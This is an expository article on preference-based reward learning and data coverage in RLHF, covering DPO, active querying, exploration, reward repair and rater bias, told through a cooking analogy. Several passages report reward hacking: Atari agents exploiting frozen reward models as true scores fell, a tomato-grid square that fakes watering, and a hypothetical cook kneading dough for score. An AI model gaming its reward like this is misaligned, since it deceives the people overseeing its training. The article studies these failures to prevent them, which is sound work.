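Labels on whole episodes can make coverage much worse. Suppose dinner consists of ten independent jobs, and the recorded cook gets each one right half the time. A perfect cook is twice as likely as the recorded cook to get any one job right, but 1,024 (2^10) times as likely to get all ten right. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes recent work that converts outcomes of whole episodes into scores for single steps. The difficulty of this conversion depends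 on the ratio for single steps instead of the much larger ratio for whole episodes, which helps a system that has done every step well but never all of them in the same episode.

Data that covers the best policy is not quite enough for learning from comparisons either. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) found in a small test problem that learning generally took fewer labels when the recorded behaviour was closer to optimal, but that data with only optimal behaviour made the reward hard to learn. If every recorded dinner is the same excellent pizza, the person has nothing worse to compare it with.

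### A third response that nobody labelled

Song and colleagues used coverage to explain why two ways of training language models on the same fixed dataset of human labels give different results. One is DPO. The other fits a reward model, then uses it to score the policy's own fresh answers and trains the policy on those scores. They call this method "online" because the answers are fresh, but no person looks at them.

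Both methods aim at the same objective:

J(π) = (average reward under π) − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

π_ref is the reference policy, meaning the model before this stage of training, which in their analysis also supplied the labelled answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. If π ever does something that π_ref never does, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and KL is infinite. The number λ sets how much this distance costs.

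Under *global coverage*, the data cover every possible policy with one finite constant. Under *partial coverage*, they cover only the policies within some KL distance of π_ref. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee anything about J, and that partial coverage is enough for the online method.

Their counterexample has three possible responses. In cooking terms, π_ref makes lasagne half the time, toast half the time and pizza never. With λ at 1, the policy that maximises J makes lasagne 73% of the time and toast 27%. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward of λ × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Suppose the implied rewards of lasagne and toast are both too low by 0.1. This small error leaves the difference between the two rewards exactly right, but it multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), or 0.905, so lasagne falls to 66% and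 toast to 24%. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the remaining 9.5% goes to pizza, which appears in none of the labels. The KL is then infinite and J is minus infinity.

The assumptions favor DPO, which makes the result stronger. Song and colleagues assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is bounded, and that the implied reward is accurate on the data up to a small average error. They even assume away the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. But they prove only that DPO *could* return such a policy, not that it usually does.

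The minus infinity comes from the KL term, not from the utility of the person's dinner. If the third dish is good pizza, the leak makes the person better off, raising average utility from 0.73 to 0.95. If the dish is spoiled chicken worth −20, the average falls to about −1.2. We can't tell from the labels whether the dish is pizza or spoiled chicken, so a guarantee has to rule out both.

The online method could fail in the same way if its reward model gave the third dish an unlimited score. Song and colleagues therefore assume that every learned score lies between −R and R. They consider this realistic because engineers routinely clip or normalise rewards during training. This assumption bounds the KL. The trained policy does at least as well on its own objective as π_ref, whose KL from itself is zero. Its average score can exceed π_ref's by at most 2R, so λ × KL is at most 2R, and KL is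 at most 2R/λ. With R at 3 and λ at 1, KL cannot exceed 6. A policy with a finite KL never cooks a dish that π_ref never cooks. DPO's implied reward has no such natural limit, because it is the logarithm of a ratio.

The policy that maximises J is π_ref reweighted by exp(r(y)/λ). Since π_ref gives pizza zero probability, this policy never cooks pizza either. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the online method comes close to the best policy that cooks only lasagne and toast, and the system can meet that guarantee and still have a shortfall of at least 2.

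Song and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to DPO, calculated from the model's own fresh answers. When summarising Reddit posts, the larger of their two models won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% with plain DPO, and its KL from the reference was 49 instead of 69. The modified method still fell short of published results for the full online method, and they concede that coverage may not explain all of the online method's advantage.

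### Rare dishes and absent ones

Later theory is more encouraging when pizza is rare in the data, but it doesn't help when pizza is absent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study the same kind of objective with a KL penalty and prove that a learner can act on its best estimates without allowing for uncertainty. For fixed data, their guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, which Song and colleagues had conjectured would not be enough for a method that relies on KL alone.

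This works because the KL penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy close to π_ref. If rewards span a range of 3, no such policy can make a dish more than exp(3/λ) times as common as it is under π_ref. With λ at 1, the limit is a factor of about 20. If π_ref cooks good pizza once in a thousand dinners, the policy that maximises J cooks it in only 1.1% of dinners, although the person likes it best. The learner's task is easy partly because the policy it has to find differs so little from π_ref.

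Reducing λ to 0.25 raises pizza's share in the target to 85%. But it would also raise the exponential factor from 20 to about 163,000, and that factor appears in the bound that Wu and colleagues prove on the losses of a learner that collects labels as it goes. The actual losses may be far below this upper bound, so this doesn't prove that learning becomes that hard, though the theorem does guarantee much less when λ is low enough for pizza to matter.

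Kim and colleagues, who show that fresh comparisons can improve coverage from round to round, also prove a limit for learners that cannot collect any. If all labels come from the starting policy, the number needed in the worst case is proportional to C/ε², where ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With fresh batches, it is proportional to C × ln(1/ε). To cut the error to a tenth, a learner with fixed data needs a hundred times as many labels, while a learner that collects fresh batches needs only some additional rounds. However, the policies in their analysis are again reweightings of the starting policy, so a dish that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero in every round.

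The data can come from a policy other than the reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses this case for tasks with several steps. It requires the data to include every action the reference policy might take in the situations the best policy reaches. A designer could therefore use recordings of a human cook, if they cover those actions in those situations. But if the reference policy never reaches for the dough, better recordings alone won't lead the KL-penalised target policy to make pizza.

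### When all the questions came early

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed an early example of the effect of stale coverage. They normally spread their questions throughout training, but in one variation they asked them all at the beginning and then trained the agent on the resulting reward model. The robotics runs used 700 labels each and the Atari runs about 5,000.

The agents did poorly. In Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of movements. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures just part of the true reward. Maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. They conclude that human feedback generally has to continue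 alongside training.

Like the lasagne cook, the Pong agent found something better than the worst outcome in its data and settled there. A plausible explanation is that an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips showed much more about losing than about winning, though the researchers don't report a count of each.

No human preference could have shifted in this experiment, because the labels came from a program that compared the true scores of the two clips. At any point in training, the program would have rated winning points as better if it had been given clips that showed it. Missing coverage is therefore enough to make a system learn a worse behavior, and when this happens in a real project, the outcome alone is not evidence that the raters' preferences have changed. The experiment is old and used small networks on simple games, but the explanation does not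 depend on network size.

### Guessing low or guessing high

A designer has to decide what score the system should assume for a dish with no labels. Suppose toast is fixed at 0 and every score must lie between −3 and 3. A *pessimistic* learner uses the lowest score consistent with the data, an *optimistic* learner uses the highest, and a neutral learner uses the fitted value, which was 0.5 for the pizza nobody had seen.

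| Learner | Score for the unseen dish | Dinner it cooks | Shortfall if the dish is worth 3 | Shortfall if it is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −3 | Lasagne | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | Lasagne | 2 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 3 | The unseen dish | 0 | 4 |

These shortfalls assume that the person gives no more labels. If they give more, the optimist's mistakes are soon corrected. A dish worth −3 loses to lasagne 98% of the time, so one or two bad dinners are enough for the labels to fix its score. The pessimist never cooks the dish, so it can't find out when it is wrong. Optimism is therefore better if the learner can still ask for labels, and pessimism is better if it can't.

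In the table, the neutral learner is as safe as the pessimist when a dish has no labels, but it can be less safe when the dish has a few. Take a new dish worth 0, which beats lasagne 27% of the time. Suppose the data include one comparison between them, and the new dish wins. Plain maximum likelihood then ranks it above lasagne, and the neutral learner serves it every night. Further labels on lasagne and toast won't change this. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a similar example, in which the person compares one pair only once. The maximum likelihood learner's expected loss stays above 0.1, while a pessimistic learner's shrinks towards zero.

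The same caution can make the pessimist reject a rare dish that is good. Suppose it switches to pizza only if random choices would produce the observed labels less than 5% of the time. Five straight wins over lasagne would be enough, since random choices would produce them only 3% of the time. But a person who values pizza at 3 and lasagne at 1 picks pizza with probability 0.88 in each comparison, and so picks it all five times with probability 0.88^5, or 53%. Even after five comparisons with a perfect pizza, there is a 47% chance that the pessimist keeps cooking lasagne.

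In theory, pessimism is preferable when learning from fixed data because it requires less coverage. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which an explicitly pessimistic learner needs only single-policy coverage, though they note that the algorithm takes too much computation to run on language models. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that a KL penalty can provide some of the same benefit. Neither approach helps with a pizza that is missing from the data, because the data don't cover the policy that cooks it.

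*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the choice as a plus or minus sign on an extra term. The method fits the labels as usual, then adds or subtracts how much reward the policy could earn if the fitted scores were right. Adding this term pushes the fit towards scores that would let the policy earn more, and subtracting it does the opposite. The sign matters little for a dish the labels cover well, but when the likelihood is flat, as it is for pizza, it can determine which dish the system chooses.

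Designers can also use optimism and pessimism at different stages. Pace and colleagues are optimistic about rewards when they choose what to ask the person and pessimistic when they choose the final policy. In a small test problem, their results got worse when they dropped the pessimism from the final step. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a similar way, but it draws every question from episodes already in the dataset, so it can't ask about a pizza nobody has recorded. That would take [methods that gather wider data](#).

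When pizza always burns, the labels establish only that a + b = −1, so an optimistic system may choose a = 3 and b = −4, which happen to be the true weights. A half-burnt pizza then scores 1, as much as lasagne, so practice is worthwhile. But a high score for good pizza doesn't teach the system how to make one. It will burn many more while learning, and if the person has to judge them all, each one gives them another reason to expect the next to burn.

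## Widening the set of episodes the human sees

A designer who suspects that something like pizza is missing can ask better questions about the episodes already in the pool from which comparisons are drawn, or add new kinds of episode to the pool. Asking better questions usually takes less effort, but if no episode in the pool includes pizza, the designer has to add one that does.

### Asking throughout training

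The simplest approach is to keep asking the human for labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues normally did. The main drawback is that someone has to stay available. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), human raters labeled new clips about every six hours while an agent learned to play.

They also froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch, with no further answers from the human. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals because they found loopholes in the reward model. Its scores climbed while the game score collapsed. A rater who is still giving feedback can mark such behaviour down as soon as it becomes common.

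A project that asks the human for labels throughout training may still ask for too few near the end. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 labels before the main training began, then collected more at a rate roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of steps so far in millions. By the end of a 50-million-step run, the rate is one-eleventh of its starting value. If pizza first appeared late in training, the human would be asked few questions about it, so it makes sense to save some labels for new kinds of dinner.

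Continuing to ask the human questions doesn't help if the system never gets near a pizza. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress, even with 6,800 labels spread over training.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A designer can also try to get more out of each label. As we saw, Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In symbols, the software picks

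the pair (A, B) in the pool with the largest variance of Pᵢ(A over B)

where Pᵢ is the probability that model i predicts. Suppose three models fit the lasagne-and-toast labels equally well, but guess that pizza is worth 4, 0 and −3. With lasagne at 1, their predictions that pizza beats lasagne are 95%, 27% and 2%. For lasagne against toast, all three predict about 73%. Pizza against lasagne would therefore be the obvious question, but the software only searches pairs in the pool. If the pool holds nothing but lasagne and toast, the disagreement about pizza never enters the calculation.

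The method can fail even when the pool contains an unlabelled pizza. If each dish has its own score and every model has the same weak penalty on large scores, the shared penalty makes them all give pizza about the same neutral score. Because the models agree, the software treats pizza's score as settled even though nobody has labelled pizza. Neural networks that start from different random weights tend to disagree more, but the size of the disagreement need not match how uncertain their scores are.

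Results with choosing clips by disagreement have been mixed. Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random because they found that using disagreement did no better and slowed down training. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing ten questions on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. The average normalised score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement, and 83 with their own method, OPRIDE.

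They argue that choosing questions by disagreement about rewards often produces questions that don't matter. In their example, two actions end the episode immediately and have very uncertain rewards, while two others earn nothing at first but lead to high rewards later. Comparing the first pair teaches the learner a lot about the reward function but nothing about the best policy, which would use neither action.

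OPRIDE therefore works with value functions, which estimate all the reward still to come. It trains one on each of two fitted reward models and picks the pair of episodes that maximises

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

This quantity is large when one value function strongly favours A and the other favours B. If V₁ gives pizza 4, V₂ gives it −3, and both give lasagne 1, pizza against lasagne scores 7. If both also give toast the same value, lasagne against toast scores 0. After the questions, the algorithm gives less weight to future rewards where its value estimates vary most, which makes it more cautious there.

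Each robot-arm dataset held 1,000 recorded episodes. A scripted controller with added noise produced the 50 better episodes, and a version that acted at random 80% of the time produced the other 950. Ten random pairs contain twenty episodes, and there is about a 36% chance that they include none of the better 50. Choosing pairs carefully therefore helps a lot, although the gains soon level off with more labels. On a hammering task, the score was 50 with ten labels, 79 with thirty and 80 with a hundred.

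Training the rewards and the policy took little more than an hour per task on one graphics card. The theoretical guarantee applies only to policies that the recorded data cover.

### Rewarding the system for trying something new

An exploration bonus is extra reward for behaviour about which the system has little data. With toast at 0, the reward model that had never seen pizza scored lasagne at 1 and pizza at 0.5. If the system cooks whichever dish has the highest score plus bonus, it tries pizza once pizza's bonus exceeds lasagne's by more than 0.5. A common kind of bonus shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, for example

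bonus = k / √(n + 1)

Here n is the number of labels that include the dish, and the designer sets k. After 99 labels, lasagne's bonus is k/10, while pizza's is still k. The difference is 0.9k, so the system tries pizza if k is above about 0.56. With k at 1, pizza's total is 1.5 and lasagne's is 1.1. With k at 0.5, pizza's total is 1 and lasagne's stays above that, so the system never tries pizza.

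Counting labels by dish doesn't work if pizza always burns, because hundreds of comparisons with burnt pizza shrink pizza's bonus as much as lasagne's. The fitted score of a good pizza is also −0.5 in that case, so its bonus has to exceed lasagne's by more than 1.5. The designer therefore has to count *unburnt* pizza separately, so that it keeps its full bonus, and raise k above about 1.7.

A bonus for untried dishes leads to some bad dinners. If there are a thousand dishes the system has never tried, and all have the same score and bonus, pizza will on average be about the 500th it tries. Many of the others will be awful, and somebody has to judge them. A long run of awful dinners might also change the judge's preferences, but that is a separate problem. A designer can reduce the number of awful dinners by giving bonuses only to dishes that a cook would recognise as dinner, but this means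 deciding in advance what is worth trying.

### Starting from a hand-written reward

People who can't write a correct reward function can often write a rough one, and a rough one may be enough to get the system making pizza. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to correct such a function. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the hand-written reward and shows the person its episodes next to those of a second policy, the reference policy. It then learns a correction g:

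repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

A label can show that the hand-written reward ranked two episodes wrongly without showing which score was wrong. The method initially favors lowering the rejected episode's score, on the assumption that designers more often reward something too much than too little. It also favors keeping g near zero where the hand-written reward already agrees with the person. Both biases weaken over successive rounds, so later labels can override the assumption.

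Suppose a designer scores pizza 3 and lasagne 1 but forgets about burning. The system makes pizza every night and burns it. Comparisons with toast show that burnt pizza is worth −1, so the correction must total −4. If changes to "pizza" and "burnt" are penalized equally, the correction is split evenly between them, and a good pizza scores 3 − 2 = 1, the same as lasagne. This is still too low, but much better than the −0.5 that came from fitting the same labels from scratch.

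Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. One square in the grid makes every tomato look watered, and the hand-written reward scores the tomatoes as if they were. A program supplied the labels from the true reward. Within the label budgets tested, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four settings. It also beat its own reference policy in all four. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one.

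These results come from three runs per setting, with no human raters. In the insulin simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The method also depends on what the designer thought to include in the hand-written reward. If that reward gives nothing for pizza, a pizza will probably appear only if the reference policy makes one. One of the theorems shows that, with unlimited noiseless labels of a particular kind, the final policy will be at least as good as the reference policy. If the reference policy makes lasagne, a final policy that also makes lasagne would satisfy this guarantee.

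### Demonstrations and the Atari study

A person who can do a task can demonstrate it to the system. Ibarz and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 on nine Atari games, including three they chose because agents rarely find rewards in them by chance. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings. Raters then compared clips of the agent's own play, and their comparisons trained a reward model that was used to train the agent further. The recordings stayed in the agent's memory throughout.

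In most runs, the "rater" was a program that compared the true game scores of two clips. Some runs also added automatic labels, each of which rated a clip from the expert above a clip of the agent's early play. The table gives average scores with 6,800 labels from the program. The runs in the last column also used the automatic labels.

| Game | Human expert | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
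|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

The five demonstration episodes of Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of play, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 an hour. Using only a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, still improved performance significantly.

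The agent still scored less than a tenth of what the expert did in Montezuma's Revenge. Better labels would probably not have closed much of that gap, because an agent with the same demonstrations and access to the true score reached only 4,640. In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent worse than plain imitation unless the automatic labels were included.

Demonstrations can also hold a system back. The Enduro expert was not very good, and agents did better without the demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled behind the wall, and agents did worse when automatic labels ranked the expert's play above their own. Similarly, if a human cook made only lasagne, imitation would make the system's dinners even less varied, and automatic labels would rank lasagne above anything else the system tried.

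Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to label clips. In the hard games, the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. Ordinary labelling mistakes, at a rate of 5–10%, explain part of the poor result in that game.

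In a kitchen, for example, a rater might prefer a lump of dough to a slice of toast because the dough looks like the start of a pizza. The reward model would then learn to reward dough, and a system that kneads dough all evening would get a high score. Instructions alone may not prevent this, since the contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Showing raters whole dinners would help, but they would produce fewer labels per hour.

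Agents have since mastered these games, but they had access to the games' scores. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common Atari test set, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It trained on the scores plus bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it could detect a good outcome as soon as it reached one. A system that learns from comparisons has to reach a good outcome and then have a person label it.

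Progress with human labels has been on easier games. Yang and colleagues recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons per game in five Atari games, none of them among the three hard ones. OPRIDE scored about 13,500 in Q*bert and 257 in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues' agents, which used demonstrations and automatic labels, had scored 14,000 and 85 in those games. The comparison is loose because OPRIDE learns from recorded play.

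### Changing the kitchen

Sometimes the surroundings determine what a system can show. A delivery robot in a town without gravel paths can't reveal how its owner feels about gravel. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, choose the environment along with the episodes. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and the amount of grass crossed, and the software keeps track of which weights are still plausible. To find a question, it goes through these steps:

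1. It picks a setting for a simulated environment, such as which roads are grass.
2. It samples several very different sets of weights from those still plausible.
3. It works out a good route for each set, as if those weights were the truth.
4. It calculates which two routes would make the most informative comparison.
5. It repeats this for other settings and asks about the best pair it has found.

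When choosing the next setting to try, the software favours those with a high expected payoff or high uncertainty, which is an exploration bonus applied to environments.

For the pizza that always burns, suppose only two fits remain plausible and they are equally likely. In one, pizza is worth 3 and burning subtracts 4. In the other, pizza is worth −0.5 and burning subtracts 0.5. We can measure a question by the information we expect from its answer, where one bit would settle which fit is right. Asking the human to choose between lasagne and toast provides 0 bits, because both fits predict a 73% chance of lasagne. Asking them to choose between a good pizza and lasagne provides 0.39 bits, because the fits predict an 88% and an 18% chance of pizza.

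If the system can't make a good pizza, the designer could turn the oven up and ask about burnt lasagne instead. Assuming again that burning lowers the reward of both dishes by the same amount, the human would choose burnt lasagne over toast 5% of the time under the first fit and 62% under the second. That question would provide 0.30 bits, over three-quarters as much as the pizza question.

Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards in three simulated tasks, with ten simulated users each. CRED reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food by road. A baseline modelled on Christiano and colleagues' method levelled off at about 0.6 and produced no useful questions after about the first eight. Choosing environments at random also did worse than CRED, except in one case in the delivery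 task.

The researchers then had 25 people answer six questions per task with each of three methods. For the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random environments and 0.51 with the baseline, although the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. For the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier to judge. The experimenters had told them what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study shows that CRED can recover a known preference quickly. People who are still working out what they like may answer differently.

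CRED needs a simulator and a lot of computing, because every candidate environment requires its own search for routes. It also needs the right list of features. If the list leaves out what the person cares about, no environment will reveal it. The three recent methods therefore suit different projects:

| Method | What the designer needs | Could the person see a good pizza? |
|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE (Yang and colleagues) | A large set of recorded episodes | Only if someone recorded one |
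| Reward Repair (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | A rough reward function and a reference policy | If the rough reward leads the system to make one, or the reference policy does |
| CRED (Tung and colleagues) | A feature list and an adjustable simulator | If the simulator can produce one |

### Letting the person search

In all these methods, software decides what the person sees. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied how that choice affects the person. One method offers whichever set of behaviours would be most informative to rank. Another, CMA-ES, samples new behaviours around the ones the person has ranked highly. Their own method, CMA-ES-IG, samples the same way but then picks options that differ clearly from one another.

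100 simulated users each made 30 rankings of four behaviours. The researchers scored how closely the learned preference matched the true one, and how good the offered behaviours were on average. Both scores run from −1 to 1 and summarise the whole session. With eight features, all three methods learned the preference about equally well, scoring between 0.83 and 0.85. But the offered behaviours scored about 0 for quality with the informative method, 0.69 with CMA-ES and 0.75 with CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG also learned the preference best, scoring 0.52 against 0.37 for the informative method.

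The researchers then had people rank the ways a robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the gestures a small robot called Blossom used to express happiness, sadness or anger. Each person tried the different methods. Participants found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than the earlier ones.

People probably like to see a system improve, but it can improve without ever showing them a dish they might prefer. If lasagne wins the early rankings, CMA-ES draws more and more of its samples from near lasagne, and CMA-ES-IG spreads its options out only within that sample. The person may see steadily better lasagne and never see a pizza, so the designer should occasionally add a dish from well outside the current range.

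In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) let 25 participants search for options themselves while designing signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps people find lost items. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement from a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 movements. Participants could pick their favourite from sets of three, or browse up to a hundred options at a time, filtering them with search terms and trying them on the robot.

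The researchers used the browsing records to learn which features of a behaviour matter to people. Their algorithm places two behaviours that a participant tried closer together than one they tried and one they ignored. In a second study, 42 new participants ranked robot behaviours. The features learned from browsing captured more of what mattered to these participants than features learned without human input, and needed fewer questions and fewer dimensions to do so. They also seemed better suited to explaining the robot's behaviour. What people choose to look at is therefore useful evidence of what they care about, and the designer can collect it without asking extra questions. But the second study compared sets of features, so it doesn't show whether people find better behaviours by browsing than from sets offered to them.

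Browsing has its own limitations. The algorithm counts every option the person didn't try as ignored, including any they never scrolled down to, much like the robot that assumed the shopper had seen both packs of peanuts. Participants also stopped when they were satisfied with a signal, so if Simon was right about how people search, many will have settled for the first one that was good enough. They also couldn't find a signal that wasn't in the database.

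For that, the designer can add an open question, such as "What would you have liked that wasn't here?" Asking takes almost no effort, and Simon's reluctant students suggest that people will volunteer better options when given the chance. The question should work well for pizza, which everyone knows, but it will miss dishes the person has never heard of. Someone whose taste has adapted to lasagne may also not think to mention pizza.

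### When the system cannot make the dish

Suppose the person does name pizza, but the system can't make one. A caterer can make it instead, and the person can compare it with the system's lasagne. Because the label compares two finished dinners, it is just as informative about the person's tastes as if the system had cooked both. Demonstrations and reference policies already add another agent's episodes to the comparisons in this way.

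The reward model may learn to recognise the caterer instead of the pizza. If only the caterer uses white plates, the labels can't distinguish "pizza" from "white plate", just as they couldn't distinguish "pizza" from "burnt". An agent can be very sensitive to such details. When Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own play, the agent's score fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The caterer should therefore also serve some lasagne and toast, and use the same plates as the system.

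A written description takes even less work to produce, and may be enough to find out whether the person wants pizza at all. Like a probe pair, it should offer a finished, well-made pizza rather than the promise of one. Turning the answer into a reward is harder. If the reward model uses a short list of features, the designer can enter "pizza, not burnt" directly and treat the answer as a label. A neural network that scores camera images can't take a sentence as input. Pictures are a middle option. Participants in Tung and colleagues' study compared routes drawn only as arrows on an image of the scene, which was enough for simple features such as distance and terrain.

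People may also imagine a better pizza than the system could make. If the system's best pizza would be worth 1.5, it would improve on lasagne by only 0.5, even though the person values the described pizza at 3. An episode from a cook with the same oven and ingredients gives a more realistic estimate.

Once the labels have established that a good pizza is worth 3 and that burning it subtracts 4, the system still has to learn to cook one. Even a half-burnt pizza scores no more than lasagne, so a system that maximizes only tonight's score will keep making lasagne. The designer can train it on pizza alone for a while, give it demonstrations to imitate, or start it on an easier oven.

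The person doesn't have to watch any of this practice. The reward model can now score burnt pizzas by itself, so the designer can wait until the pizzas are worth eating before asking for more comparisons. The person may then overestimate how reliably the system makes pizza, but this shouldn't affect which of two finished dinners they prefer.

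## Allowing for standards and beliefs formed by earlier episodes

When a good pizza finally appears in a comparison, the person judging it may already have seen weeks of toast or watched twenty pizzas burn. This history can change their answers even if their preferences stay the same, with pizza at 3, lasagne at 1 and toast at 0. They may judge a dinner against earlier dinners, or judge an unfinished dinner by how they expect this system to finish it.

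### The same step from three different dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's ratings of behaviour depend on the behaviour that came before it. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the trainer rated the dog on a slider that ran from punishments, such as scolding or a mild electric shock, to rewards, such as praise and treats. The researchers coded these ratings from −50 to 50.

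Each trainer heard that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green. An alright dog avoided the green but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog then did the task three times. It behaved as described on the first two runs, but on the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the trainers' ratings of the first step of the third run, which was identical for every dog.

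| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

In each group the ratings differed significantly from zero. Ratings by trainers of bad dogs also differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both). Ratings by trainers of alright and good dogs did not differ significantly, so the lower mean for alright dogs may be due to chance.

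Trainers praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. They all had the same instructions, so differences in what they wanted from the dog are unlikely to explain this. However, they had been told how good their dog was as well as seeing it perform, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from watching the two earlier runs.

### Feedback as a measure of improvement

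MacGlashan and colleagues suggest the *advantage function* as a model of such feedback:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following π, and V^π(s) is the expected total from following π from s onward. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the learner would normally do.

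If each dinner is a single choice of dish, Q is the dish's utility and V is the average utility of the dinners the system currently makes. The person's feedback on the same lasagne then depends heavily on the system's habits:

| What the system usually cooks | V | Advantage of lasagne |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt pizza | −1 | 2 |
| Toast | 0 | 1 |
| Lasagne | 1 | 0 |
| Good pizza | 3 | −2 |

The person values lasagne at 1 in every row. A learner that treated the feedback as lasagne's reward would overrate the dish after a run of burnt pizza and rate it as worthless after a month of lasagne.

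The dog experiment fits this model only roughly. An alright step from an alright dog has an advantage of zero, but trainers punished it. Some of them may have compared the step with what they had seen a good dog do. The experiment is good evidence that earlier behaviour affects ratings, but weaker evidence for this formula.

MacGlashan and colleagues think this way of giving feedback is worth using. A trainer can praise a clumsy improvement, then punish the same behaviour once the learner can do better. Trainers also praise the right action less as the learner adopts it, which saves them effort. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating to adjust the policy directly. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum, where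 no small change would improve it. They used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot.

But COACH would not help a cook that never tries pizza. If the cook keeps making lasagne, the human gives it a rating of zero, which leaves the policy unchanged, and the human never rates pizza. From the ratings alone, a designer couldn't tell this cook from one that had reached the best possible dinner.

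A moving standard affects comparisons less, because V is subtracted from both options and cancels. But many projects show people short clips instead of whole episodes, and two clips usually end in different situations. The person then expects different things to happen after each clip, and these expectations don't cancel.

### Judging a clip that stops halfway

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. A person sees a clip of each and says which is better. The example has no numbers, so suppose each clip lasts three moves, every move gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 5. After the cliff clip the car is two moves from its destination, and after the safe clip it is four moves away. If it drives perfectly from there, it will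 gain another 5 − 2 = 3 on the cliff road and 5 − 4 = 1 on the safe road. If it goes over the cliff, it gets −7 instead of 3.

There are at least three ways to score such a clip. In each case, the scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of utilities:

- Partial return: score = the sum of r_t
- Regret: score = the sum of A\*(s_t, a_t)
- Belief-based: score = the sum of A^π_belief(s_t, a_t)

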